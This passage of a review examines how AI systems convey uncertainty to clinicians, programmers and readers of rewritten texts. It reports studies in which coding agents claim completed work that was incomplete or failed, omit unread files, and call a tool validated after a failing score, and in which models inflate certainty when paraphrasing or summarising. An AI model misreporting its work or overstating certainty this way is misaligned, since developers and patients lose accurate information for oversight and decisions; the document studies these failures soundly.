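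Advice shown with a low confidence percentage reduced clinicians' agreement by 0.19 points and their trust by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, compared with advice shown without a percentage. Clinicians also took longer over it, an increase the paper calls small, although its estimates imply about 50% more time. High confidence had no significant effect on trust, agreement or time, although the abstract states that it substantially increased trust.

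The results for accuracy are hard to interpret. The table reports a significant drop of 1.5 percentage points with high confidence, and a drop of 8.7 points with low confidence that was not significant. Nothing obvious in the design explains why one estimate is so much more precise than the other. The abstract attributes the drop with high confidence to overreliance, but a drop of 1.5 points is weak evidence for that.

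Even the clearer results on agreement and time may not be due to the percentages. The AI would tend to be less sure about difficult images, and clinicians might agree less and take longer on those images even without seeing a percentage. Everyone also saw the advice without percentages first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. A firmer test would show different clinicians the same image and diagnosis with different percentages. Kim and colleagues varied hedges in this way when they asked lay people medical questions.

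The wording of confidence labels can also mislead. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024), 20 radiologists assessed seven chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer, before and after seeing an AI's findings. The AI labelled each nodule benign or malignant, with high, medium or low confidence. A nodule labelled malignant with "high confidence" had a 38% chance of being malignant, while one labelled benign with "low confidence" had a 94% chance of being benign.

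The labels compared each result only with others of the same kind, so a claim labeled "low confidence" could be far more likely to be true than one labeled "high confidence". A radiologist who looked only at the icons could easily have missed this, although the screen also showed the percentages. After seeing the AI's findings, the radiologists changed their estimate of cancer risk in 32 of 140 assessments and their advice on follow-up in 12. Because everyone saw the labels, the experiment can't show how much they contributed to these changes.

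Uncertainty scores don't stop clinicians from accepting errors either. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts who saw scores with an AI's classifications of blood cells still agreed with wrong ones in 12 of 30 responses, though they might have accepted more without the scores. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026), a review, suggests that when uncertainty information is complex or fits badly into their work, clinicians may ignore it and treat the output as simply correct or incorrect.

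Clinicians can also feel less confident in their own decisions when an AI tool shows its uncertainty. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found this among 16 health professionals using a scheduling tool. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether they had been overconfident before. The task was planning shifts, so the result may not carry over to diagnosis.

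### Doubt that the clinician already has

Some clinicians give an AI's predictions too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions brought no improvement on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own information.

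An AI's hedge is often not independent of a radiologist's own doubt, because both have the same cause. If a scan is blurred, the radiologist is already unsure, and the AI may write "possible nodule" only because of the same blur. A radiologist who treats the hedge as a second reason for doubt counts the blur twice. The hedge would be more informative on a clear scan, where the radiologist had seen no reason for doubt.

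Agreement can mislead in the same way. In the interview study *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German trainee in general practice described "a false sense of security" when an AI suggested the diagnosis the trainee already had in mind. If both worked from the same few symptoms, the AI's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Trainees in the study also said language models could sound very certain and reveal their limits only when challenged.

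How well clinicians cope with a wrong estimate also depends on their training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast imaging reports. Each report included an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage and a statement interpreting it. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw one version of each case.

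Residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine follow-up, in 84.0% of cases with a suitable estimate and 67.3% with a wrong one. Nearly all of the difference came from the ten residents in their first three years, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. The ten senior residents' accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.3%. When the estimate was wrong, junior residents' median confidence in it was 3 out of 5, and senior residents' was 1. So the junior residents had some doubt about the wrong estimates but often followed them anyway.

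The percentage in this experiment was the patient's risk of cancer, not the AI's confidence in its estimate. The residents were not told how certain the estimate was, and knowing this might have warned the junior residents that it was unreliable.

Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The early run of correct suggestions may have built enough trust that even experts followed many of the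 wrong ones, and a product that is usually right would build trust in the same way.

### Hedges in the wording of advice

None of these trials showed clinicians the same AI sentence with and without a hedge such as "may" or "I'm not sure, but". *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that fluent, assured language may make clinicians more likely to accept an AI's errors, but notes that the studies it identified hadn't tested this directly. Evidence on lay people can't answer this question, because clinicians have more knowledge to check the AI's answer against and face different consequences if they are wrong.

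The closest evidence comes from studies of how forcefully an AI gives advice. Jackson and colleagues found two such studies. In one, clinicians agreed with an AI more when it told them what to do than when it only described its findings. In the other, assertive advice improved some of the clinicians' attitudes towards the system. Neither result shows whether a softer tone would reduce agreement with wrong advice more than agreement with right advice.

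AI text can also express doubt by listing several possible diagnoses, as doctors do in a differential diagnosis. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, as five diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

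When the AI listed five possible diagnoses and the top one was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong, even though a list of five leaves the question open. They repeated the AI's error in 25% to 31% of cases when it gave a wrong single diagnosis, and in 30% when its step-by-step reasoning was wrong. Overall, radiologists were 2.5 percentage points more accurate with the list than working alone, a difference that could be due to chance, and 12.2 points more accurate with step-by-step reasoning.

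Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look like a complete set, so radiologists stop thinking of others. A statement such as "other causes remain possible" might prevent this, but the experiment didn't include one.

The comparison puts the list format at some disadvantage. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it wrote a list, five when it gave a single diagnosis and four when it reasoned step by step. The radiologists in each group therefore saw different errors, and the lists' errors may have been more convincing. The researchers also didn't ask for a diagnosis before showing the advice, so a radiologist who would have made the same mistake alone counts as following the AI. When they analyzed only the cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in all three formats, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

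Clinicians can respond to a hedge only if the model writes one. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* compared GPT-5's answers with four guidelines on bowel conditions, which grade the strength of each recommendation and the quality of the evidence. GPT-5 followed the guidelines closely regardless of the grades, and its wording reflected the grades better when the researchers told it to match them. A doctor who gets a guideline's advice without its grade may treat a weak recommendation as a firm rule.

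### When the patient reads the note

Patients may also read hedges that clinicians write for colleagues or with a lawsuit in mind. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act expanded patients' access to their clinicians' notes through online portals. A colleague will probably take "low suspicion for malignancy" as mild reassurance, but a patient may notice only that the doctor has thought of cancer.

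Research on how doctors communicate doubt gives some idea of how patients might react. According to the studies that Zhou and colleagues cite, patients may take unexplained uncertainty as a sign of indecision or poor care, but doctors who acknowledge it clearly and with empathy may strengthen their relationship with the patient. Patients who read a note in a portal see the hedge without the conversation, so they seem more likely to react badly unless the note also explains what the doctor is unsure about and what will happen next.

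The study of AI-drafted notes didn't examine what patients understood. A clinician's edit could make the record more accurate but still confuse the patient, for instance by changing "you have a viral infection" to "viral infection favoured". The patient may also be wrong about who wrote the hedge, because a signed note doesn't show whether it came from the doctor or the software unless the clinic marks the AI's words.

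## How programmers treat doubt in code and in agents' reports

A programmer who doubts a piece of AI-written code can often check it by running it. Early tools such as GitHub's Copilot suggested a few lines at a time, and programmers read the code itself. Coding agents now edit many files and run commands, sometimes for hours, then write a report of what they did. Developers rarely follow each step, so they may have little besides the report to help them decide whether to accept the work.

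*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which such a report contained a hedge. An agent rebuilt a plugin for the program OpenCode and tested it alone, with a simulated client. The agent reported that the plugin "should start normally". The user tried the plugin immediately, and it hung. "Should" expresses some doubt, but it doesn't tell the user that the agent never tried the plugin inside OpenCode. Yang and colleagues suggest giving the test result and adding, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked," which tells the user which test to run.

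### Highlighting doubtful code

Before agents were common, researchers tried marking doubt in the code itself. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short tasks, each with a faulty suggestion from OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model. Each programmer did one task without highlights. In another, the tool highlighted the tokens (names, symbols and other small pieces of code) that Codex had given the lowest probability. In the third, it highlighted the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit. To predict these edits, the researchers had other programmers correct the same suggestions and highlighted any token that at least four out of six had changed. Each method highlighted about 200 characters in total.

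| | No highlights | Improbable code | Code likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes (limit of 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Automated tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| The same tokens left unchanged by people who saw no highlights | – | 76.8% | 53.5% |

Highlighting improbable code gave no benefit over showing no highlights. When the highlights marked code that programmers were likely to edit, they finished significantly faster than when improbable code was highlighted, and added significantly less code than with no highlights. The differences in test results could be due to chance.

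The last two rows show how highlighting changed what people edited. Programmers left 53.5% of the code that was likely to be edited unchanged without highlights, and 35.3% when it was highlighted. Highlighting improbable code made almost no difference, and one participant called those highlights "noise" and ignored them.

Improbable code and wrong code are different things. Suppose a model writes this Python code to add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*:

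```python
total = 0
for i in range(1, n):
    total += i
```

In Python, `range(1, n)` stops at *n* − 1, so code that uses it to sum the numbers from 1 to *n* gives 3 instead of 6 when *n* is 3. The model might have given the variable name `total` a probability of only 0.5, because `result` and `s` were also good names, and given the mistaken `n` a probability of 0.9, because `range(1, n)` is common in the code it learned from. Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted tokens with a probability below 0.694, so their method would highlight the harmless name and miss the mistake. The shaded words in the experiment on medical questions had the same weakness.

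The highlights on likely edits were based on corrections people had already made to those exact suggestions. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on records of what programmers change, but their experiment doesn't show how well that would work. Their result, like that of the puzzle experiment that placed hedges on known errors, is closer to a best case than to what users would get.

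Even accurate highlights may make people less careful about the rest of the code. In one task, deleting a highlighted zero made the program pass every test, but it still failed on one unusual input. Three of the nine programmers who saw that highlight submitted this faulty code, as did five of the 21 who didn't. The three submitted it sooner, after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 7.53 minutes for those with no highlights and 9.05 for those with highlights on improbable code. This hints at overreliance, but the groups were small.

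### What agents leave out of their reports

An agent's report on hours of work can mislead even if it contains no wrong code. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. They then compared each report with a record of what the agent had read. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

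By this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, and checked whether the agents reported them:

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Agent left a file unread and admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 | 76.8% |
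| Agent left a file unread and didn't disclose it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Agent left a file unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading. They make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs overall, and 59% to 96% for each model. In a further experiment, six of the models opened more files when they had to delegate part of the review to other agents. But 83% to 100% of each model's incomplete reviews still failed to disclose the gap.

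These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files and scattered the evidence for each defect, partly because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from developers' conversations with agents in public projects and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. The developers had agreed to log their sessions, so they were probably early adopters, and the rate may differ in private company projects.

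Yang and colleagues examined the kinds of false claims agents make, using a separate collection of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated success, for instance by saying a job was complete when one part still didn't work. In addition, 13.3% misreported something the agent had observed or done, 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8.3% credited work or evidence to the wrong source, file or version.

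The 69.3% is a share of only the errors that users caught and agents admitted. Suppose agents make 100 false claims that a program works and 100 false claims about why it had failed. Users might catch 60 of the false claims of success, because the program still breaks, but only 20 of the false explanations, because a wrong explanation can go unnoticed once the program runs. If the agents admit every error that users catch, overstated success will make up 75% of the recorded errors, although it was only half of all errors. The bias could also go the other way, because users may not notice that a program fails on a rare input. Yang and colleagues also left out 56 claims because they couldn't tell from the records what had happened.

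An agent that leaves out a caveat may be unaware of the problem rather than hiding it. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) had an agent handle orders and staff schedules in business software, using two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded. The researchers point to the feedback it received, since a misspelled field name produced an error message but a broken company policy often produced none. When told to buy only from American vendors, the agent wrote code that looked for words such as "American" and "Northern" in the vendors' names. The code ran, so the agent got no sign that it had failed.

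Doubt can also disappear when software shortens an agent's history. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that resumed work and reported "done", which matched the notes it had inherited but not the code.

### What an admission of failure is worth

If agents so often leave out their failures, the reports that admit them may deserve more attention. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. The researchers compared 61 final reports with the agents' own records, including the feedback each agent received as it worked.

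| Final report | Reports | Contradicted by the agent's own records |
|---|---|---|
| Claims completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admits partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

In one of the nine cases, an agent built on Qwen3.6 called its web-research tool complete and validated. One round earlier, a judge had given the tool 5 out of 100 on both trial tasks and reported that its citations didn't match.

The other 31 claims of completion weren't necessarily true. Wang and colleagues counted a report as contradicted only if the agent's records showed it was wrong, not if the tool later failed on new tasks. Most of the tools did badly on new tasks, and those that agents built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100.

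The figures suggest that an admission of failure is informative, while a missing caveat is only weak evidence of success. The sample is small, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If contradictions were equally likely in both kinds of report, all nine would fall among the 40 claims of completion only about 1.6% of the time. This calculation treats the reports as independent, although they came from only five models working on the same tasks. And 21 reports can't show that admissions are always accurate. Even if 13% of admissions were contradicted in the long run, a sample of 21 would contain no contradictions about 5% of the time.

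The low success rate is a bigger problem than the sample size. When nearly every job falls short, an agent that always writes "only partly finished" will almost always be right, but its admissions won't help anyone tell good work from bad. Admissions, like hedges, are less useful the more often they appear when nothing is wrong.

Smyth and colleagues didn't measure how often agents falsely admitted a gap in complete runs. Agents admitted the gap in 19.6% of incomplete runs, so if they also reported one in 20% of complete runs, a reader would learn almost nothing from an admission. The high rate of missed defects after admissions suggests that the admissions were informative, but many of them came from a task on mathematical proofs, where the defects were especially hard to find.

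The evidence about missing caveats is firmer. Suppose, in the agents' favour, that they never admitted to a gap in a complete run. That leaves 988 reports without an admission, and 366 of them describe complete reviews:

$$\frac{366}{366 + 213 + 409} \approx 37\%.$$

A missing admission is good evidence of a complete review only when agents regularly disclose their failures. Across all runs, 32% of reviews were complete, and the absence of an admission raises the chance of a complete review from 32% to only 37%, or less if agents made false admissions in complete runs. If agents admitted 90% of their incomplete reviews, about 83% of the reports without an admission would describe complete ones.

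At the rates in this study, a developer should check the work whether or not the report contains a caveat. Even without one, the chance of an incomplete review is 63%, far above the 8.3% threshold in the earlier example of a five-minute check and a one-hour loss. A caveat is useful mainly because it can show the developer where to look first, and "I did not open the payment files" does this much better than "some issues may remain".

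### What developers say they do

Developers know that agents' reports can be wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41% said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. When reviewing an agent's code, 63% said they compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines and 38% relied on automated tests. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents write.

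The developers' answers also suggest that those who review an agent's code carefully aren't necessarily more careful about approving its actions. Agents often ask permission before they run a command or open a sensitive file. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67% said so, and the difference could be due to chance.

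Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since people who use agents more may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. General awareness of risk might affect a particular decision as little as a general disclaimer does.

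For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the same large company. When they couldn't read everything, some of the 17 treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Passing tests can reassure developers in the way a citation reassured the physicians in the earlier experiment. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which an agent's work passed 225 tests and the agent reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong place.

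### What developers did with agents' work

Surveys can't show whether developers read a caveat, or whether they then reviewed the code, ran tests or accepted the work. None of these studies compares developers who received the same change with and without a caveat in the report, so the evidence on behaviour is indirect. Yang and colleagues say the effect of their proposed reports on readers' decisions still needs testing.

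After users found a false claim in Yang and colleagues' cases, clearing up the problem took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity, not counting the time users spent reading and typing. In the slowest tenth of cases, agent activity took more than 32 minutes. These users had all challenged a claim, so the cases don't show how often developers leave false claims unchallenged.

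An agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge (accept) or reject. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 public pull requests in which agents tried to make software run faster. Maintainers merged 57% of those they had decided on. The merge rate rose with the agent's track record in the project, from 31–37% to 70%. The researchers found no such difference linked to the pull request's description, tests or reported measurements.

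Merging a change wasn't a reliable sign that it worked. When Qi and colleagues ran 30 of the merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, 3 improved speed by less, and 9 gave no significant gain or made things slower. In one project, an agent claimed to have cut a task from 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Maintainers discussed the change and merged it within 1.1 hours, and nobody reported repeating the measurement, though they may have done so without recording it publicly.

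Studies of other kinds of pull request have had mixed results on how much the wording matters. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests from agents and also found that the submitter's attributes mattered most. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, found that clear text was among the best predictors of acceptance. Their data included pull requests from both people and agents and weren't limited to speed improvements, which may explain why their result differs from Qi and colleagues'. Neither finding shows how maintainers respond to hedges, since a clear description can have many caveats or none.

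The closest measurement of how programmers respond to doubt comes from automated checks, which many projects run on every proposed change. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds that maintainers would merge an agent's pull request. At that rate, three failed checks would lower a 60% chance of merging to about 48%. The failures may not have caused all of this drop, because changes that fail checks are often worse in other ways. A failed check is also a more specific warning than "this may need review", since it identifies a test that the developer can run again.

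Sometimes developers merge a change before such a warning can appear. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of one financial technology startup, describes eight linked pull requests merged on the same day. Six of them were merged before the tests on their final version had started. This broke no rule, because the company's approval requirement didn't cover the branches (separate working copies of the code) that received those changes.

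A public record may not show whether a person read an agent's report. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 1,249 of 11,048 closed pull requests from agents had no human comment, although someone may have read them without commenting. For 57 merges at the startup, agents wrote the change and submitted the approval, while the company's records showed one person approving another's work. If the agent that wrote the change had included a caveat, its first reader could have been another agent.

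## How hedges disappear when a model rewrites a text

Many people now read a model's version of a text instead of the original, so a hedge that the model drops can't affect them. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a chest X-ray report. The radiologist had noticed extra empty space behind the breastbone and listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease, among the possible explanations. When the researchers asked the small model Qwen3 8B for a paraphrase, it gave COPD as the cause.

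This is a case of certainty distortion, a change in expressed certainty during a rewriting that was meant to preserve meaning. If *c* is a text's expressed certainty on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is

$$\delta = c(\text{rewritten text}) - c(\text{original text}).$$

The distortion rate is the share of rewritings in which δ is not zero. Belem and colleagues split it into upward shifts, where the new text sounds more certain, and downward shifts, where it sounds less certain. If 20 of 100 rewritings sound more certain and 10 sound less certain, the distortion rate is 30%. A change from "possibly" to "probably" counts the same as a change from "possibly" to a flat statement. The rate also does not measure whether the original was right.

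### Measuring a change in certainty

Certainty can't be measured directly, so Belem and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that compares texts. They gave the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, the original and the rewritten text without labeling which was which. It rated whether one communicated the main finding more confidently and, if so, whether clearly or slightly. The researchers ran each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. If the judge picked a different text each time, they counted the pair as unchanged.

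To test the judge, the researchers had 129 people rate pairs from a set of 240. People agreed only weakly with one another (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The rank correlation with the average of other people's ratings was 0.34 for a typical person and 0.47 for the judge. The judge therefore predicts how a group of readers will see a pair better than one reader picked at random, although that is a modest standard when readers disagree so much.

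The researchers also tested an earlier version of the judge on examples with known answers. It detected 99 of 100 texts that they had made less certain and 91 of 100 that they had made more certain. But it also reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, 9 upward and 4 downward. Some of those pairs may have differed, since the researchers often disagreed about them. Even so, a measured distortion rate of around 13% could be mostly error, and a slight upward tilt could come from the judge.

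### What happens in a single rewriting

Belem and colleagues tested five models on 397 sentences stating scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences came from a group selected for uncertain language. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific ones as a *New York Times* journalist might, and the X-ray ones in simpler language for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewritings that changed the expressed certainty:

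| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, for patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

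Most of these figures are far above the judge's likely error rate, though GPT-5.4 nano's 12.5% is not. The rates for news are high partly because asking a model to write like a journalist also means asking for a bolder style. Paraphrasing is a better test because the request doesn't call for a bolder style, and the models still changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of scientific findings when paraphrasing.

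Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception. It raised and lowered certainty about equally often on scientific text, and lowered it more often than it raised it on X-ray reports. GPT-5.4 nano was also roughly balanced on scientific text, but raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it on X-ray reports.

Rewriting could tend to raise certainty simply because hedged sentences have more room to become certain. Belem and colleagues checked this by comparing equal numbers of the least and most certain sentences. On scientific text, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

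Larger models still distorted certainty. On news rewriting, the distortion rate was 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, against 74.8% for the much smaller Haiku. The full GPT-5.4 did no better than the nano version, at 46.1% against 44.3%. It raised certainty in 15.1% of its news sentences, so it must have lowered it in 31.0%. When it paraphrased X-ray reports, however, it mostly raised certainty, which accounted for 16.2 points of its 19.0% distortion rate.

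A model that shortens a sentence may cut its hedges as padding. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But shortening can't be the whole cause, because several models raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of the news sentences whose length they changed by at most one word. Word choice also matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often used phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", which present a result as settled without shortening the sentence.

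Belem and colleagues also asked the models for their views on each scientific claim, to check whether models strengthen claims they already believe. They found no meaningful link between a model's views and whether it made a claim stronger or weaker. Models may instead have picked up the habits of science journalism from their training texts, or learned to sound decisive because human raters prefer it. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

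### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

Several models may rewrite a text before anyone reads it, and an agent similarly rewrites its own notes each time it shortens its working history. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared every version with the original. Nearly all the change in scientific findings came in the first paraphrase, but X-ray reports kept gaining certainty in later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences in these reports after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

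That is a large increase, but smaller than simple arithmetic would predict. If every paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of raising a sentence's certainty, and no later paraphrase could undo the change, the share after five would be

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%.$$

The sentences aren't all equally at risk, however. "The right lung is clear" has no hedge to lose. Suppose that half of the sentences can't become more certain, and that each paraphrase strengthens 40% of the others that are still intact. The first paraphrase then affects 20% of all sentences, as before, but after five the share is

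$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.6^5) \approx 46\%,$$

which is much closer to the 40% that the researchers found. Later paraphrases may also put back some doubt. So the slower growth doesn't mean that a hedge that survives the first paraphrase is safe. In this example, it faces the same 40% risk every time.

Much longer chains can have a different result, making hedged texts more assertive and emphatic texts less so. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight through 100 steps of Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling it each time to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. The wording of the original versions ranged from "remains speculative" to "mathematical fact", and their assertiveness scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale of 0 to 10. By the end, all ten scored around 4.4, with 0.6 points between the highest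 and the lowest.

A chain like this destroys the information that hedges carry, even though it doesn't make everything sound certain. A reader of the final version can't tell whether a moderately confident sentence began as speculation or as an established result.

Readers may even prefer the relayed version. Ghafouri and Ferrara showed people either the original texts or the relayed ones. People rated the relayed version of a hedged text as more credible (4.42 against 3.78 out of 7) and its level of confidence as more appropriate (4.74 against 3.72). The original was an extreme example written for the experiment, so people may simply have liked the more natural prose. But nothing in their ratings suggests that they noticed the missing doubt.

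Repeated processing by a model can change a text's facts as well as its certainty. In Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, a small Llama model translated a news item from English to Thai and back 100 times. The original was about a fine for a lorry driver whose load had wrecked a passing car, and the final version was about compensation for a small car that had collided with a rock. The study didn't measure certainty, but it found that stricter instructions and less random word choice slowed the drift from the original.

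### Summaries of clinical records

The X-ray sentences in these tests were short, and the models had to rewrite each one as a single sentence. A hospital is more likely to want a long record condensed. Du and colleagues tested this with 1,200 clinical documents that averaged 572 words. A program had marked 9,184 claims in them, along with the words showing how certain the writer was. Three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) wrote either a summary for the next clinician or a plain-language version for the patient. All three models date from 2025 and were smaller than the leading models of the time.

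Each model worked with a basic prompt and with a guarded one, which told it among other things not to turn uncertain statements into definite ones. These are the ranges across the three models:

| Task and prompt | Claims kept in the text | Kept claims with the same level of certainty | Kept claims made definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, basic | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary, guarded | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |
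| Patient version, basic | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, guarded | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |

The percentages in the last two columns cover only the claims that the model kept. With the basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept half of the claims and preserved the certainty of 45.6% of those, so about 23% of the original claims appeared in the summary for the next clinician with their certainty intact. With the guarded prompt, 39% did. Omitting a claim is often right in a summary, but omitting "cannot exclude pulmonary embolism" hides the doubt as completely as removing the hedge would.

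When rewriting a text, models made a claim less certain in only about 1% to 2% of cases. Clinicians who edit AI drafts add some hedges, but a patient who receives the plain-language version usually can't tell that a hedge is missing.

Plain negations such as "no evidence of pneumonia" make up 3,233 (35%) of the marked claims, but they aren't hedges. Du and colleagues don't report separately how well models kept them. If models preserve negations more easily than hedges, the table overstates how well they preserve hedges. For example, if negations made up 35% of the claims in a summary and the model preserved 70% of them, an overall rate of 45% would mean that it preserved only about 32% of the hedges.

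Other errors may make the models look worse than they are. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the marked claims and found 82% correct. A patient version might replace "cannot be excluded" with "we can't be sure it isn't there", and if the scoring missed the new hedge, it would count the claim as definite. The reported outcomes also leave out about 7% to 10% of the kept claims in summaries and 12% to 16% in patient versions.

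The contrast with another result from Belem and colleagues suggests how much the method matters. When their models paraphrased or simplified the whole findings section of an X-ray report, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of the sentences. Those sections averaged 71 words and consisted mostly of definite observations, and the models had little need to cut anything. Belem and colleagues also haven't fully validated their judge for whole documents. They measured how often the certainty of a typical sentence changes, whereas Du and colleagues counted only claims with a marker of certainty and favoured documents with many kinds of doubt.

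Ordinary quality checks would miss most of this damage. Du and colleagues also scored the rewritten texts with BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. With the guarded prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the certainty of 62.5% of the claims in its summaries, up from 43.3%, but its BERTScore rose only from 83.5 to 85.9. A single word such as "possible" has little influence on the score of a long summary.

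### Asking for accuracy and asking for hedges

Telling a model to be accurate can make it more likely to overstate a text's conclusions. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the original, such as "the drug is effective" in place of "the drug was superior to placebo over 26 weeks". The odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times as high when the prompt included "do not introduce any inaccuracies" as when it simply asked for a summary.

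Only 20 of the original medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. With the plain request, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries had one, and with the accuracy instruction, 80 did. The odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled, from 1.9 (65 to 35) to 4 (80 to 20), though the number of broad summaries rose by only 23%. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24.

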